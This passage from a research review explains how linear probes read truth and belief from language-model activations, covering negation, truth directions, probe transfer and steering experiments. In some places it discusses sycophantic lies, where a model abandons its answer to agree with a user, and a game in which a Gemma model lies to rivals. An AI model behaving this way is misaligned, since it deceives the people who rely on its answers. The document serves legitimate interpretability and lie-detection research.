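An example with two coordinates shows why this helps. Let the first coordinate be 1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 otherwise, and let the second be 1 if it is about to reply "Yes" and −1 if it is about to reply "No". When the question is "Is the answer correct?", a correct answer gives (1, 1) and an incorrect one gives (−1, −1). A readout trained on these points has the direction (1, 1). When the question is "Is the answer incorrect?", the points become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the readout gives both a score of 0. The paired difference between the two questions is (0, 2) for the correct answer and (0, −2) for the incorrect one, so the expression subspace is the second coordinate. Removing it leaves the direction (1, 0), which separates correct from incorrect answers under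 both questions.

Jang and colleagues tested this on correctness, on entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and on the safety of responses. The AUROCs under negated questions were as follows:

| Judgment | Original readout | Without the expression subspace | New readout trained on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
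| Safety | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The corrected readout thus did about as well as one trained with labels for the new question. Jang and colleagues did use examples of negation to build the subspace, but these came from other tasks. For correctness, they used negated questions about entailment and safety. They also report that a method using labels under two reply formats did about as well on correctness. The expression subspace therefore reduces the need for labels but doesn't do better than methods that use them.

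As the content-style theorem suggests, comparing the pairs removes only what changes within them, and labels have to select the model's judgment from what remains. Asking whether an answer is incorrect, instead of correct, changes neither what the model believes about it nor what an evaluator would accept. Both therefore remain after the comparison, so these pairs can't separate the model's belief from the approved answer.

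In one variation, Jang and colleagues replaced the benchmark labels with the model's own Yes/No verdicts, so they didn't need to know the right answers. They then looked at cases in which the model contradicted itself when they negated the question. The corrected readout, applied to activations from the negated question, predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This is good evidence that the model's assessment persisted while its reply changed. But the readout recovers the answer the model would give to a plain question, and a sycophantic model's answer to that question would also be sycophantic.

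The disruption arises late in the network. Halfway through, the original correctness readout scored 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one. At 90% of the depth, it scored 0.813 and 0.632. Ally-only probes in Jayabahu's game also reversed in the later layers, so both experiments support reading judgments before the model prepares its reply.

### Truth, probability and the word "not"

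Earlier, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) separated truth from probability to test whether truth probes merely detect probable text. For plain statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and the probability assigned by the language model LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85. For negated statements it was −0.63, because the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false.

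Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish probable from improbable text, and it did worse than chance at identifying true statements when truth and probability conflicted. Probes trained on labeled true and false statements transferred much better, especially in larger models, which suggests that they don't detect only probability. In the two larger models tested, probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish-to-English translations. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

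Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, then explained why probes trained only on plain statements often fail on negated ones. They found two directions, which we can call t_G and t_P. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements of both kinds. The *polarity-sensitive* direction t_P separates them among plain statements and reverses among negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation related to truth is then

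$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

For plain statements this is τ(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular, a true negated statement gets a score of

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, and backwards if t_P is longer. Adding labeled negated statements to the training data separates the two directions, as adding rival trials does in Jayabahu's game.

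This accounts for the reversal in early layers that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found. That paper also measured the share of truth-related variation along each direction in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each had about 0.33, and in deeper layers t_G dominated. The two-dimensional picture thus seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

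In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested which direction a method would find in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, without any information about negation. The method uses pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It subtracts one activation from the other and takes the top principal component of the differences. Swapping the true and false statements in a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, which doesn't affect the component, so the calculation doesn't require knowing which statement is true. Vicidomini stresses that writing the pairs does require this knowledge, and that a label is also needed to set the sign of the result.

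A direction estimated from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on negated statements, but finding it required labels for both truth and polarity. When Vicidomini mixed plain and negated pairs and withheld the polarity labels, the top component had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.157 with the general one.

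This is unsurprising given the geometry. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If both have length 1, their sum, which gives the general direction, has a squared length of 2 − 0.83 = 1.17, and their difference, which gives the polarity-sensitive direction, has a squared length of 2 + 0.83 = 2.83. The polarity-sensitive direction accounts for more variation, so a method that looks for the most salient direction finds it first. The top component did not correspond to truth even when each pair contained one true and one false statement.

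### Whether one direction serves every kind of statement

Whether truth has the same direction in different kinds of statement seems to depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

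"Transferred" here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low standard. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was around layer 12, where the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Still, the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more uniformly.

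A probe trained on simple statements can fail on harder ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on a version with only two cities, which requires no real counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the count was right, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe used. For simple facts, adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the best direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

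An angle between two probes is weak evidence by itself, since it can differ between models that make exactly the same predictions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a better measure:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It stays the same if one applies an invertible linear map to the activations and adjusts the probes to match, so it avoids the ambiguity of ordinary angles. In the paper's experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

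Probes in that model transferred well among five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and events in fiction. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with the user. These lies are the most relevant test for a belief probe because the approved answer and the model's belief should differ. A probe trained on labeled examples from all the datasets did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. A general direction therefore existed, but the probes trained on ordinary statements had not found it.

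Some of these cases may not have been lies. The researchers first recorded the model's answer without any context. They then repeated the question with a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated a different answer, and they counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model's belief may sometimes have changed. In those cases, a probe that read the belief correctly would appear to fail.

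### How much disagreement a probe needs

Labels that usually agree can cause trouble even without perfect aliasing. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for four properties, such as tense and sentiment, and controlled how strongly two of the values were correlated in the training data. In two small language models, linear probes trained with labels recovered the properties equally well at correlations up to about 0.5, and less well above that.

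For two yes/no labels that are each positive half the time, the correlation is twice the rate of agreement, minus one, so a correlation of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of examples. If the truth and the approved answer agree on 95%, the correlation is 0.9, far beyond the range in which the probes were unaffected. The threshold may differ for larger models and for truth, but it suggests that a few disagreements in a large dataset may not be enough to separate the two, in which case researchers would have to seek out or construct more.

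### From decoding to belief

In nearly all these experiments, the labels record what is true, and the researchers chose statements the models probably understood, so what the models believe matches what is true. Testing a belief probe also requires questions on which the model is confidently wrong. If a probe gave the right answer to such questions, it would be detecting something other than the model's belief.

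In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors agreed that the general direction could be a combination of features that happened to track truth in the data tested, rather than a single feature of the model. Such a combination could fail on different data.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires changing the activations, and the results of such experiments are mixed. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along probe directions and measured how far this made LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change). One truth direction scored 0.85, but a direction for probable text scored 0.70 despite being a poor truth probe on many datasets. A strong effect on the model's answers therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

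A good truth probe may also have little effect on the model's answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most domain-specific directions slightly increased Llama-3.1-8B's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Mueller and colleagues found that steering one property often changed others, even when probes could read the properties separately.

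Jayabahu's game gives the sharpest contrast. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the strengths tested. In a version of Gemma that lied because of its instructions, the same kind of direction moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 37% and 52% on trials where the flag was 1. The ally-only probe was much worse at reading the truth, but its direction moved that rate between 16% and 93%.
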